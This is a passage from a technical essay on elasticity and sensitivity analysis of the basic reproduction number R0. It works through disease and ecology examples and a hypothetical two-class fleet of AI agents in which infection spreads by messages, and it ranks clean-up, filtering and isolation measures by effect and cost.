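| Clean-up while latent | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Clean-up while infectious | 0.25 | −1 |

The four elasticities sum to zero, as they should. Clean-up during latency looks weak partly because its starting rate is low. Doubling that rate to 0.2 per day cuts R0 from 0.96 to 0.80.

The same calculation gives the effect of isolation without clean-up. Suppose defenders move infected N agents into class S at a small rate, leaving the infection in place. Removing agents from N reduces R0 in proportion to v_N, and adding them to S raises it in proportion to v_S, so the net sensitivity is −R0 (v_N − v_S) x_N / (v·w), or −0.51. Cleaning up the same agents at the same rate has a sensitivity of −3.56, about seven times as large. Isolation reduces R0 much less because an infected S agent causes nearly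 as much later spread as an N agent, mostly by staying infected for longer.

Removal from one state can increase spread. In van den Driessche's model of anthrax in animals, infection comes from carcasses and spores. Faster death from anthrax raises R0, with an elasticity of 0.404, because animals that die leave infectious carcasses and animals that recover do not. (The formula printed beside this value has a stray minus sign.) Faster recovery has an elasticity of −0.409, and faster consumption of carcasses has the strongest effect, with an elasticity of −0.962. The eight elasticities in the paper sum to −0.005. They exclude natural death while infected, which also produces carcasses. If the number of animals stays fixed, its elasticity is 0.005, which brings the sum to zero.

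### Parameters that enter several entries

Elasticity extends from matrix entries to any parameter θ through the quantity (θ/R0) × ∂R0/∂θ, which van den Driessche calls the elasticity index or normalised sensitivity index. When θ is a factor in several entries of K, its index is the sum of their elasticities.

Van den Driessche applies the index to Wonham and Lewis's 2008 model of West Nile virus. Its K has two non-zero entries, for the birds infected by a mosquito and the mosquitoes infected by a bird, each with an elasticity of ½. The biting rate multiplies both entries, because a mosquito must bite once to catch the virus and again to pass it on, so its index is 1. The probability that a bite infects a bird and the probability that a bite infects a mosquito each appear in only one entry, so each has an index of ½. The death rates of infected birds and of mosquitoes each have an index of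 −½. Van den Driessche concludes that reducing bites has the largest proportional effect.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that mosquitoes' birth rate equals their death rate, which keeps the population constant even if they die sooner. If a fixed number of mosquitoes hatched each day instead, spraying would shorten their lives and also leave fewer of them per bird. The index for mosquito death would then be −1, the same size as the index for biting.

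Overlooking an indirect effect like this can reverse the sign of a result. Caswell gives an example from a songbird model in which males are scarce and unmated females don't breed. If an analyst treats the matrix as fixed, the elasticity of population growth to the proportion of chicks that are female is +0.545. When the calculation includes the resulting shortage of males, the elasticity is −0.669. Caswell says he had recommended the incorrect method in an earlier book.

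Kamba, Eze and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Control Measures for Vector-borne Diseases Using a Multistage Vector Model*, model one vector and several host groups, divided by characteristics such as the protection they use. Their R0, which counts growth over a full cycle from mosquito to host and back, is a sum with one term per host group, multiplied by factors that describe the mosquitoes. A parameter that multiplies only one group's term has an elasticity equal to that group's share of the sum, so elasticities can differ widely between groups. If people without bed nets accounted for 70 per cent of the sum, a 10 per cent fall in the chance that a bite infects them would lower R0 by 7 per cent.

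Mosquito survival matters far more, because it enters the formula several times. A mosquito alternates between seeking blood and resting, and must survive a fixed number of these cycles before it becomes infectious. Better survival means more mosquitoes, a larger fraction that become infectious, and more bites from each infectious mosquito. With ℓ cycles of incubation and a probability Q of completing each cycle, the elasticity of R0 to the chance of surviving a rest is ℓ + 1 + 2Q/(1 − Q). For the invented but plausible values ℓ = 3 and Q = 0.6, this is 7. Reducing the chance of surviving a rest by 1 per cent would therefore lower R0 by about 7 per cent, or about 3.5 per cent if R0 were defined as growth per generation.

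Exponents in the formula can be a misleading guide to elasticity. The rate at which mosquitoes approach hosts appears squared, but it cancels with the square of another term that is proportional to it. The rate therefore affects R0 only through mosquito survival. Kamba and colleagues include the second square in their derivation but omit it from their main formula, so an analyst who copied that formula would get the wrong elasticity.

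### Factors multiplied together

An entry of K is often a product. In the agent example, the N-to-S entry of 0.40 could come from 4 messages per day to S agents, a 2 per cent chance that each message infects its reader, and 5 infectious days. If two parameters a and b appear in a model only as the product ab, R0 is some function g(ab), and

```
a × ∂R0/∂a = ab × g′(ab) = b × ∂R0/∂b
```

Dividing by R0 shows that the number of messages and the chance of infection per message have equal elasticities, whatever their values. Both elasticities are 0.204, the same as that of the N-to-S entry. The number of infectious days has a higher elasticity, 0.652, only because it also multiplies the N-to-N entry.

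The tie holds for large changes too. Halving either the number of messages or the chance of infection gives an R0 of 0.964. Elasticity can't help a defender choose between rate-limiting messages and filtering them, so the choice again depends on feasibility and cost.

Expressing a parameter differently can appear to break the tie. Suppose the 2 per cent chance of infection is the failure rate of a filter that stops 98 per cent of harmful messages. The elasticity of R0 with respect to the failure rate is 0.204, but with respect to the success rate it is −0.204 × 98/2, or about −10, because raising the success rate by 1 per cent, from 98 to 98.98 per cent, almost halves the number of messages that get through. Both elasticities are correct and describe the same filter. But an analyst who compared the filter's success rate with the message volume for rate-limiting would rank the filter higher,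 with an elasticity about fifty times larger in magnitude, only because of how the parameter was expressed.

Cholera is a real example of tied measures. People catch it from contaminated water or directly from one another. Van den Driessche uses estimates from a 2006 outbreak in Angola in which water contributes 4.84 to R0 and direct contact 1.05, for a total of 5.89. Because the contributions add, the elasticity of R0 to each one is its share of the total, 0.82 for water and 0.18 for direct contact. The water contribution is a product of the rate at which people catch cholera from water, the rate at which patients shed bacteria into it, and how long the bacteria survive there. Supplying clean water, improving sanitation and treating the water act on different factors, but the elasticity of R0 to each factor has the same magnitude, 0.82.

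These numbers assume that shedding bacteria into water does not count as a new infection. Van den Driessche also gives the version in which it does, which moves shedding from V to F. The same estimates then give an R0 of 2.79, with elasticities of 0.38 for the water factors and 0.23 for direct contact, so water still ranks first but by much less. If the water contribution were 1.5 instead of 4.84, the ranking would depend on the version. Water would rank first in the original version (0.59 against 0.41) and direct contact in the other (0.39 against 0.30). The ratio between the elasticities is the same in both versions only when R0 is 1.

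### Parameters that cannot change independently

Contact between people is mutual. If 100 teachers each meet 50 pupils a day in a school of 1,000 pupils, each pupil meets 5 teachers a day on average. A measure that halves the first number must also halve the second. In general, c_ij N_i must equal c_ji N_j, where N_i is the size of group i and c_ij is the number of contacts a member of group i has with group j.

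Contact estimates rarely satisfy this constraint exactly, so Korir and Vizi impose it by averaging the two estimates of total contacts for each pair of groups. With 16 age groups, K has 256 entries but only 136 independent contact rates, 16 within groups and 120 between groups. The chain rule then gives the response of R0 to each rate by summing the rate's effects through every entry it influences.

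The same could apply to agents. If N and S agents communicate through one shared channel, cutting its capacity by 10 per cent might reduce infection by 10 per cent in both directions. The elasticity of R0 to the channel's capacity would then be 0.204 + 0.204 = 0.408, close to the 0.448 for the N-to-N route. Ranking the entries individually would put each direction far below the N-to-N route and understate the potential effect of a measure that acts on both.

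Other constraints reduce the effect of a measure. Suppose S agents read a fixed number of messages per day, half from N agents and half from other S agents. If a rule makes them read 10 per cent fewer messages from N agents, they will read 10 per cent more from S agents. The elasticity of R0 to the share from N agents is then 0.204 − 0.143 = 0.061. R0 falls only to 1.085, compared with 1.070 if the S agents had read fewer messages from N agents without replacing them.

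Each of these problems can be fixed by writing the model in terms of quantities that can change independently, such as the channel's capacity or the share of messages from N agents, and differentiating with respect to those quantities.

### Computing the derivatives

Automatic differentiation is the practical method for a model with dozens of rates. The analyst writes a program that calculates R0 from the independent parameters, and the software applies the chain rule to each arithmetic step. This gives every derivative to within rounding error, without anyone differentiating F or V by hand. PyTorch, the machine-learning library that Korir and Vizi use, has this feature.

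Caswell calls the traditional alternative, recomputing R0 after a small change in each parameter, "notoriously unstable". The estimate includes the effects of curvature if the change is large, and rounding errors dominate the difference in R0 if the change is very small.

Automatic differentiation gives exact derivatives of the program as written, even if the program treats two linked contact rates as independent. The sum rule can catch some other mistakes. The elasticities of all the parameters measured per unit of time must add up to zero, so any other total means a rate is missing or in the wrong place.

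## From derivatives to a ranking of interventions

Elasticities compare equal percentage changes, but a defender's options rarely produce equal changes. One measure might shorten infections by a fifth, while another halves the chance that a message infects its reader. To rank them, an analyst has to work out which entries of K each measure changes, by how much, and at what cost.

### Measures as patterns of change

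Van den Driessche points out that a control aimed at one host type generally changes one row of K if it acts on susceptibility and one column if it acts on infectivity. A narrower control may change a single entry, as preventing contact among children would in an age-structured cholera model.

Let c_ij be the fraction that a measure removes from entry k_ij, with zero for entries it leaves alone and a negative value for any it raises. To first order, the measure lowers R0 by the fraction

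```
Σ e_ij × c_ij
```

summed over all entries. Consider three possible measures for Matsuoka's two classes of agent. The sizes of their effects are invented.

- Measure A cleans up infected N agents 1.25 times as fast. Infections in N agents then last 20 per cent less time, so both entries in the N column fall by 20 per cent.
- Measure B blocks half the transmission from N to S, for example by filtering messages on that route. Only the N-to-S entry changes.
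- Measure C halves the susceptibility of S agents, whatever the source of the infection. Both entries in the S row fall by 50 per cent.

For A, the sum is 0.20 × (0.448 + 0.204), which is 20 per cent of N's class elasticity. The table compares the first-order estimates with exact values from recomputing R0, which is 1.092 before any intervention.

| Measure | First-order fall in R0 | Exact fall | Exact R0 |
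|---|---|---|---|
| A: faster clean-up of N | 0.20 × 0.652 = 13.0% | 12.9% | 0.951 |
| B: half of N-to-S blocked | 0.50 × 0.204 = 10.2% | 11.8% | 0.964 |
| C: S half as susceptible | 0.50 × 0.348 = 17.4% | 16.7% | 0.910 |

C lowers R0 the most, because it cuts its entries by 50 per cent, while A cuts its entries by only 20 per cent. A defender who looked only at class elasticities would work on N instead, because its elasticity is 0.652, compared with 0.348 for S.

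C's lead therefore depends on the estimates of what each intervention can achieve. If the defender could cut S's susceptibility by only 38 per cent, C would do no better than A. A would also match C if it made clean-up 1.35 times as fast instead of 1.25. Estimates like these usually come from engineering judgement or a small trial, and they deserve as much scrutiny as the entries of K.

Ecologists faced the same problem when they used elasticities to choose conservation targets. Caswell (2000), in *Prospective and retrospective perturbation analyses*, says that a high elasticity identifies only a potential target, because the rate may be difficult or impossible to change.

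### Dividing by cost

An intervention's cost can matter as much as its effect. Baxter, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Accounting for management costs in sensitivity analyses of matrix population models*, object that traditional elasticity analyses leave cost out. They note that population growth is often most sensitive to adult survival, but that raising adult survival isn't necessarily the best way to manage the population.

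Suppose, hypothetically, that A takes 10 weeks of engineering work, B takes 6 and C takes 20.

| Measure | Cost in weeks | Exact fall in R0 | Fall per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12.9% | 1.3% |
| B | 6 | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| C | 20 | 16.7% | 0.8% |

These costs reverse the ranking. C would give the best value only if it cost less than 1.29 times as much as A and less than 1.42 times as much as B.

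First-order estimates can get such comparisons wrong even when they rank the benefits correctly. If A took 7 weeks instead of 10, its estimated fall would be 1.9 per cent per week, compared with 1.7 for B, so A would rank first. The exact falls are 1.8 per cent per week for A and 2.0 for B, which puts B first.

Value per week is a sensible criterion when a defender can adopt any amount of each measure within the time available, but it is less reliable when measures are all or nothing. With 20 weeks available, the defender could adopt C alone, for an R0 of 0.910, or A and B together, for an R0 of 0.831 with four weeks left over. If the aim is only to get below the threshold, B is enough and takes the least time.

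The threshold can also make the choice of measures change abruptly. Suppose every entry of K were 20 per cent higher, so that R0 started at 1.311. No single measure would then bring R0 below 1. A and B together would bring it to 0.997 for 16 weeks' work, while B and C together would take 26 weeks and leave it at 1.007, even though that pair includes the most effective single measure. With margins this small, slight errors in K or in the estimated weeks of work could change the choice. Salomon, McCarthy and colleagues include uncertainty about management costs in sensitivity analyses in *Incorporating Uncertainty of Management Costs in Sensitivity Analyses of Matrix Population Models*.

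### Large changes and curvature

Elasticities are slopes at the current values of K, so they become less accurate as changes get larger. One test is to compare the linear and exact estimates of how far a defender must cut a single entry to bring R0 down to 1. The linear estimate divides the required 8.5 per cent fall in R0 by the entry's elasticity. The exact estimate comes from Matsuoka's threshold condition, k_SN × k_NS = (1 − k_NN) × (1 − k_SS).

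| Route | Linear estimate of the cut | Exact cut needed | R0 after the linear estimate's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 19% | 20% | 1.005 |
| N to S, or S to N | 41% | 37.5% | 0.989 |
| S to S | 59% | 73% | 1.015 |

A defender who relied on the linear estimate for S to S would remove 59 per cent of that transmission and still have a growing outbreak. The error is largest for this route because it has the lowest elasticity and so needs the largest cut. The target reproduction number, T, gives the exact cut for any chosen set of entries. Van den Driessche shows that removing more than a fraction 1 − 1/T of those entries' transmission ends the outbreak. For the N-to-N entry, T is 1.25, which gives the 20 per cent in the table.

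The errors have opposite signs because R0 is convex in the N-to-N entry and concave in the N-to-S entry. Cutting N-to-N spread makes N agents a smaller share of cases, so the next cut affects fewer infections. A 20 per cent cut lowers the sensitivity of R0 to that entry from 0.652 to 0.579. Cutting N-to-S spread makes N agents a larger share of the remaining cases. It also raises the reproductive value of an S agent relative to that of an N agent, which now infects fewer S agents. Both changes increase the sensitivity of R0 to the N-to-S entry, which rises from 0.558 to 0.755 when the entry is halved.

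Second derivatives measure this curvature. With two types, let D be the gap between the two eigenvalues of K, which is 0.985 here. Then

```
∂²R0/∂k_NN² =  2 k_NS k_SN / D³ =  0.461
∂²R0/∂k_SN² = −2 k_NS² / D³     = −0.633
```

Adding half the second derivative times the square of the change improves the linear estimate. For measure B, which removes 0.20 from the N-to-S entry, the linear estimate of R0 is 0.981, the second-order estimate is 0.968, and the exact value is 0.964.

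When two groups have similar reproduction numbers and barely infect each other, D is close to zero. The curvature can then be very large, so rankings of such groups are fragile.

Recomputing R0 exactly takes a fraction of a second for a matrix of ordinary size, so second derivatives are rarely needed for the final ranking. They are more useful for identifying misleading elasticities.

### Diminishing returns on a percentage scale

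Returns seem to increase when the N-to-S entry is cut in steps of 0.1, since each step lowers R0 by more than the last. They diminish when the cuts are proportional. The first halving of the entry lowers R0 by 11.8 per cent and the second by 8.9 per cent.

This holds for every entry of every K, because the logarithm of R0 is a convex function of the logarithms of the entries. The entries of Kⁿ add up to the number of infections n generations after starting with one infected host of each type, and the nth root of this total approaches R0 as n grows. The total is a sum of products of entries of K, so its logarithm is convex in the logarithms of those entries. Taking the nth root and letting n grow both preserve this convexity.

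Elasticities are the slopes of this convex function, so they give a limit on what any measure can achieve:

```
new R0 ≥ old R0 × Π (1 − c_ij)^e_ij
```

The symbol Π means the product of the factors for all entries. For A, B and C the limits are 0.944, 0.948 and 0.858, all below the exact values. Because the formula underestimates R0, an analyst can safely discard any measure whose limit is above 1. In the more infectious fleet, where R0 starts at 1.311, the limits are 1.13, 1.14 and 1.03, so an analyst could conclude without recomputing R0 that none of the three would be enough on its own.

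### Recomputing after each measure

Each measure changes w and v, which changes the value of every other measure. The table gives R0 after one measure and after adding a second.

| Already in place | Add A | Add B | Add C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.951 | 0.964 | 0.910 |
| A | – | 0.831 | 0.763 |
| B | 0.831 | – | 0.840 |
| C | 0.763 | 0.840 | – |

C is the best first measure. But once B is in place, adding A lowers R0 more than adding C, because B and C both act on the N-to-S route and B has already halved it. C and A complement each other because C raises the class elasticity of N from 0.652 to 0.810, so faster clean-up of N agents lowers R0 by 16 per cent instead of 13.

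Updating the elasticities after each step helps, but it doesn't always identify the best next measure. After B, the new elasticities still rank C slightly ahead of A, with predicted falls in R0 of 14.7 and 14.1 per cent. The exact falls are 12.9 per cent for C and 13.8 per cent for A. A defender choosing among a handful of measures can avoid the problem by computing R0 for every combination, since even ten measures have only 1,024 combinations.

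All of this assumes that the entries a measure does not target stay fixed. If blocking one transmission route increased transmission through others, some of those entries would rise, and the analyst would have to include the increases in the measure's pattern of change.

### Explaining past change and predicting future change

Elasticities belong to what Caswell calls prospective analysis, which predicts how growth would respond to a specified change in a rate. Retrospective analysis divides a change that has already happened among the rates that changed. In demography, the usual method for retrospective analysis is the life table response experiment.

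Matsuoka's controlled version of the fleet, in which R0 falls from 1.092 to 0.381, illustrates the difference. Multiplying the change in each entry by that entry's sensitivity, evaluated at the midpoint between the two matrices, gives the entry's share of the fall.

| Route | Before | After | Cut | Contribution to the fall in R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 0.75 | 0.35 | 53% | 0.286 |
| N to S | 0.40 | 0.08 | 80% | 0.168 |
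| S to N | 0.55 | 0.10 | 82% | 0.175 |
| S to S | 0.45 | 0.12 | 73% | 0.094 |

The contributions add up to 0.723, close to the actual fall of 0.712. The N-to-N route accounts for about 40 per cent of the total even though it had the smallest percentage cut.

This breakdown can't identify the next target. Suppose the controls had left the N-to-N entry at 0.75 and changed the other three as before. That entry would have contributed nothing to the fall, so a retrospective analysis would rank it last. But its elasticity in the resulting fleet would be 0.96, so almost any further progress would have to come from it. Caswell compares the mistake to judging a medical treatment by the heritability of the condition it treats. Heritability describes the causes of past variation between people, but a treatment may work by changing something that never varied.

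Some ecologists have rejected the distinction as unhelpful for conservation, arguing that elasticities alone can mislead managers when rates vary. Their concern is compatible with Caswell's point. A record of past changes can't rank targets, but it is evidence of how far an entry can move, which the prospective calculation needs. If earlier filters have never cut N-to-S transmission by more than 30 per cent, a plan that assumes a 50 per cent cut needs some justification.

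### Spreading a budget over many measures

A defender can apply many measures to varying degrees, such as scanning twice or ten times as often, and must decide how much to spend on each. If R0 falls smoothly with spending, then under the best plan the last pound spent on each funded measure lowers R0 by the same amount. The plan leaves out any measure whose first pound would lower R0 by less.

Suppose the defender can speed up clean-up in either class at the same price per percentage point of its original rate. A small budget should all go to N, which has the higher class elasticity. But the return on further spending there falls as N's clean-up improves. Once N's clean-up is about 33 per cent faster and R0 has reached 0.919, some of the additional money should go to S. If the budget covers 100 percentage points in total, the best split is about 71 for N and 29 for S, which gives an R0 of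 0.713. An even split gives 0.728. Spending everything on N, the class with the higher elasticity, is the worst of these three plans and gives 0.746.

With dozens of host types, trial and error becomes impractical. One solution uses the fact that R0 is the smallest number r for which some positive mix of cases w satisfies Kw ≤ r·w in every row. In the agent example, an even mix of N and S requires r to be at least 1.30, and only the true case mix allows 1.092. A computer can therefore search for the spending plan and the case mix together, making r as small as possible without calculating an eigenvalue at each step.

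This search is a geometric program, a problem whose costs and constraints are sums of products of powers of positive variables, with positive coefficients. *Analysis and Control of Epidemics* (2015), a survey of spreading processes on networks, explains that replacing each variable with its logarithm makes such a problem convex. A computer can then solve it efficiently, and the search cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum.

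Preciado, Zargham and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Network Protection Against Spreading Processes*, apply the method to a network in which every node has its own infection and recovery rates. Preventive spending lowers a node's infection rate and corrective spending raises its recovery rate, each within set limits. They find the allocation that makes an outbreak shrink fastest for a given budget, and the cheapest allocation that makes it shrink at a given rate. Because they target the growth rate per unit of time, not R0, recovery rates enter with a minus sign. Geometric programs don't allow this, so they replace each recovery rate with a ceiling minus that rate.

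Their example covers 56 airports, each with more than 10 million incoming passengers a year, and the 1,843 direct flights between them. Without protection, a hypothetical infection would grow. In the cheapest plan that makes it shrink, airports receiving fewer than 5 million passengers a year from the other 55 get nothing. Those receiving between 5 and 8 million get only corrective resources, and those receiving more get both kinds. With a budget 50 per cent larger, every airport gets some corrective resources. Similarly, in the two-class example, a small budget is concentrated on one class and a larger one is spread over both.

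Busier and better-connected airports generally receive more spending. But when Preciado and colleagues compare the spending with PageRank, a score that rates a node highly if other highly rated nodes link to it, they find that some airports receive more than others with higher scores. *Bio-Inspired Framework for Allocation of Protection Resources in Cyber-Physical Networks* (2015) reports the same for several simple rules based on a node's position in the network. Protecting the best-connected machines first is a reasonable shortcut, but it can waste part of the budget.

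Later work covered more kinds of measures. *Traffic Control for Network Protection Against Spreading Processes* (2013) adds traffic limits on individual links, which correspond to single-entry measures such as B, and optimises them together with prevention and correction. *Data-Driven Control of the COVID-19 Outbreak via Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (2020) uses Google mobility data to weigh restrictions on visits to different categories of place against their economic cost.

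*Convex Optimization of the Basic Reproduction Number* (Smith and Bullo, 2021) extends the method to R0 itself. It shows that, in the notation used here, R0 is the smallest r for which some positive vector x satisfies Fx ≤ r·Vx. V has negative entries for hosts arriving from other infected states, but moving these to the left-hand side makes every term positive. An analyst can then minimise R0 within a budget, or find the cheapest way to keep it below a chosen limit, directly from the transmission and removal rates. However, the total rate of leaving each state must be a single product of powers, so the standard form doesn't allow two separately adjustable ways of leaving the same state.

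Smith and Bullo tested their version on 2,000 models of an epidemic in California's 58 counties, with contact between counties estimated from mobile phone data. Each model had different transmission, incubation and recovery rates. In 1,270 of them, R0 stayed above 1 whether the budget was spent on minimising R0 or the growth rate. In these models, minimising R0 gave a lower peak of infections than minimising the growth rate in 84 per cent of cases and fewer total infections in 83 per cent.

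Those percentages show how often one target did better, but not by how much. All 2,000 comparisons used a budget of 0.1, where a budget of 1 pays for the maximum vaccination effort in a single county. Smith and Bullo examined three models across a range of budgets, and total infections were very similar for both targets when budgets were small. Above a budget of 2, minimising R0 had a modest advantage, and it spent a larger share of the budget on vaccines than minimising the growth rate did.

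The optimal plans also depend heavily on the assumed cost curves. Preciado and colleagues gave every airport the same curve, in which each extra unit of spending brings a smaller improvement. They chose this shape by analogy with the engineering of reliable systems, and Smith and Bullo used curves of the same form. The cut-offs at 5 and 8 million passengers depend on that choice as much as on the flight network. For a defender without reliable cost data, an exact comparison of a few concrete measures, such as the one for A, B and C, is probably more useful than a precise optimum.

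## Rankings by speed, outbreak size and harm instead of R0

The rankings so far all order interventions by how much they lower R0. A defender may care more about how fast an outbreak grows, how many hosts it reaches, whether it takes off at all, or how much damage it does. Each of these outcomes has its own sensitivities, and the best target for one can be a poor target for another.

### Growth per day

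R0 counts infections per generation, however long a generation takes. Consider a hypothetical system, separate from Matsuoka's, in which N hosts stay infected for one day on average and S hosts for ten, so the removal rates are 1 and 0.1 per day. An infected N host infects 1.5 other N hosts, an infected S host infects 2.0 other S hosts, and each infects 0.1 hosts of the other type. Multiplying each column of K by that type's removal rate gives F, and subtracting V gives the change per day:

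```
K = | 1.5  0.1 |     F − V = | 0.5  0.01 |
    | 0.1  2.0 |             | 0.1  0.1  |
```

R0 is the dominant eigenvalue of K, which is 2.02. The growth rate r is the dominant eigenvalue of F − V, which is 0.50 per day. Each diagonal entry of F − V is the rate at which infections would grow in one host type alone. In ten days, an outbreak would grow about 150-fold among N hosts alone and would not quite triple among S hosts alone.

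The two measures favour opposite targets. S has 96 per cent of the elasticity of R0, but N has 99 per cent of the sensitivity of r to the two types' own net growth terms. Halving what one type passes on shows how much this matters:

| | R0 | r per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.02 | 0.50 | 1.4 days |
| N hosts pass on half as much | 2.00 | 0.10 | 6.8 days |
| S hosts pass on half as much | 1.51 | 0.50 | 1.4 days |

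A defender who needs two weeks to prepare a permanent fix should start by controlling N, which slows the outbreak. But controlling N alone can't end the outbreak, because S hosts sustain it on their own.

*Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* argues that researchers have relied too much on reproduction numbers and that r can also measure how hard an outbreak is to eliminate. R0 suits measures that cut all transmission by the same fraction, because the outbreak ends once that fraction exceeds 1 − 1/R0, which is about 50 per cent here. For measures that add the same removal rate for every infected host, r is more suitable because it falls by exactly that rate. A scanner that cleaned up every host slightly more often than once in two days would therefore be enough to end this outbreak.

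The growth rate r is also easier to observe. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* points out that analysts usually estimate a reproduction number above 1 because cases are already growing, and that the growth rate gives the same information more directly. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022) adds that the reproduction number is sensitive to modelling assumptions. But estimating r from case counts isn't enough to rank targets, because its sensitivity to each type's rates still depends on F and V.

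The number of infections by a fixed date tends to rise with r, because a small change in r compounds every day. *Sensitivity analysis of a branching process evolving on a network* models an influenza-like outbreak in 114 US cities linked by air travel. If the outbreak starts in New York, a 1 per cent rise in transmission there raises total infections after two weeks by about 14 per cent. For Orlando, where transmission is lower, the figure is about 5 per cent. Orlando's elasticity peaks after about ten days and then falls, as infections carried to cities with faster transmission come to outnumber those in Orlando.

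Rankings by these outcomes don't always conflict. In a four-node example from the same paper, four birth rates rank in the same order for population size at a fixed time, total births so far, R0 and the chance of extinction. Individuals at every node have the same death rate, so no node has the large speed advantage that N has here.

### Agreement at the threshold

The rankings by r and R0 must agree when R0 is 1. To see why, recall that x = V⁻¹w is the expected time that a new infection drawn from the case mix spends in each infected state. Rearranging vK = R0·v and Kw = R0·w gives

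```
v·(F − R0·V) = 0     and     (F − R0·V)·x = 0
```

Diekmann and colleagues use the first of these equations in their proof that R0 crosses 1 exactly when r crosses 0. At R0 = 1, v and x are therefore the left and right eigenvectors of F − V, with eigenvalue r = 0. Applying the sensitivity formula to F − V, and setting R0 to 1 in the earlier formula for F and V, gives

```
dr  = v·(dF − dV)·x / (v·x)
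dR0 = v·(dF − dV)·x / (v·w)
```

The numerators are identical, so every sensitivity of R0 equals the corresponding sensitivity of r multiplied by the same number, (v·x)/(v·w). With one host type and one infectious state, that number is the mean infectious time. R0 and r therefore give the same rankings for equal absolute changes and for equal percentage changes. For percentage changes, an analyst should compare the absolute change in r per 1 per cent change in each rate, not the elasticity of r, which is divided by r and so becomes infinite at the threshold.

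In the hypothetical system, if defenders cut all transmission by the same percentage, the ranking by r reverses well before R0 falls to the threshold of 1. Every 10 percentage points of the cut lowers N's own growth rate by 0.15 per day but S's by only 0.02. N and S become equally important to r at a cut of 31 per cent, when R0 is still 1.40. At the threshold, S accounts for 99.6 per cent of the sensitivity. A defender who starts with N for speed should therefore recalculate the ranking often.

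Matsuoka's baseline fleet is already close to the threshold. With the clean-up rates assumed earlier, faster clean-up of N and of S rank in the same order by r as by R0, for both absolute and percentage increases. For an equal absolute increase in the clean-up rate, the effect on R0 is 2.1 times as large for S as for N, and the effect on r is 1.6 times as large.

### Total infections below the threshold

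When R0 is below 1, every outbreak eventually ends, but new ones can keep arriving from outside. The useful question is then how many infections each introduction causes. One introduction leads to K infections in the next generation, K² in the one after, and so on. The sum I + K + K² + …, where I is the identity matrix, equals (I − K)⁻¹. For Matsuoka's controlled fleet, where R0 is 0.381:

```
K = | 0.35  0.10 |     (I − K)⁻¹ = | 1.56  0.18 |
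    | 0.08  0.12 |                 | 0.14  1.15 |
```

The column totals show that one N introduction yields 1.70 infections in all, including itself, and one S introduction yields 1.33.

The sensitivity of this total resembles that of R0. Let t_i be the total number of infections that result from one type-i infection, and n_j the expected number of type-j infections per introduction. Then

```
∂(total)/∂k_ij = t_i × n_j
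```

Here t replaces the reproductive value and n replaces the case mix. Unlike the case mix, n depends on where infections enter, so the ranking does too.

In the controlled fleet, N agents account for 89 per cent of the elasticity of R0. But if all introductions arrive in S agents, cutting what S agents pass on by 10 per cent prevents 0.038 infections per introduction, while the same cut for N agents prevents 0.012. If all introductions arrive in N agents, the cut prevents 0.005 infections when applied to S agents and 0.110 when applied to N agents. Cuts to infectivity and susceptibility also no longer have equal effects. With introductions in S agents, a 10 per cent cut in what S agents catch from other agents prevents 0.020 infections, about half as many as the same cut in what they pass on.

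Far below the threshold, preventing introductions may achieve more than further reducing spread. Suppose 10 infections a month arrive in N agents and 50 in S agents. The expected total is 83.5 infections, including the 60 introductions. Perfect isolation between agents would prevent only the other 23.5, while blocking half of the introductions into S agents would prevent 33.

Just below the threshold, small reductions in spread greatly reduce outbreak size. With one host type, the average outbreak size is 1/(1 − R0), which is 10 at an R0 of 0.90 and 100 at 0.99. The influenza model puts the critical vaccination level at 69 per cent of the US population. With ten more people vaccinated than that level requires, an outbreak starting in New York would infect 11,000 people on average, and one additional vaccination would prevent about 880 of those infections. This extreme example is only illustrative,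 because nobody could target a threshold that precisely in a population of 312 million. Outbreak sizes also vary widely around the average, since most introductions this close to the threshold cause few infections and a few cause enormous numbers.

### The chance that an introduction dies out

An outbreak with an R0 above 1 can still die out by chance, especially if a few hosts cause most of the transmission. Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one infected host dies out. If that host infects m others, the outbreak ends only if all m resulting chains end, which has probability qᵐ. Averaging over the possible values of m gives an equation for q.

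Epidemiologists often describe this variation with a negative binomial distribution. Its dispersion parameter is usually written k, but κ here to avoid confusion with the entries of K. Low values mean high variation between hosts, as *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* explains. The equation is then

```
q = (1 + R0·(1 − q)/κ)^(−κ)
```

and q is its smallest non-negative solution. At an R0 of 3 and a κ of 0.16, roughly the variation that researchers estimated for the first SARS virus, *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives a survival chance of 24 per cent. If all hosts were equally infectious and the number each infected varied only by chance (a Poisson distribution), it would be 94 per cent.

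This variation can reverse a ranking by R0. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimates a κ of 0.1 for COVID-19, where about 10 per cent of cases may have caused 80 per cent of transmission. Suppose one network has that κ and an R0 of 2.5, while a separate network has an R0 of only 1.3 but equally infectious hosts. A single introduction has a 14 per cent chance of taking off in the first network and a 42 per cent chance in the second. A defender who expects one or two introductions should therefore worry more about the second. After 20 separate introductions, an outbreak is at least 95 per cent likely in either network, and the higher R0 of the first becomes more important.

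Two measures that lower R0 equally can also differ in how often they let an outbreak take off. Suppose R0 is 3 and κ is 0.16. One measure blocks each transmission with probability one half. Another completely isolates a random half of hosts before they can infect anyone. Both reduce R0 to 1.5, but the chance that an outbreak takes off is 10 per cent under the first measure and 5 per cent under the second. The chance is exactly halved because isolation ends half of introductions immediately, and the rest produce unisolated infections in the same pattern as under the first measure.

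*Sub-spreading events limit the reliable elimination of heterogeneous epidemics* compares measures by how much they reduce variability in transmission, holding the average reduction fixed. Limiting the largest transmission events reduces variability most when control is weak, but acting on events that cause few infections reduces it most when control is strong. The paper therefore compares measures by how predictable they make an outbreak, which is a different goal from lowering the outbreak's chance of survival.

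With several host types, each has its own extinction probability and equation. A defender who can inspect only some arrivals could rank the types by these probabilities. The paper on branching processes gives exact sensitivities for the probabilities, except at the threshold, where the formula fails.

### Weighting infections by harm

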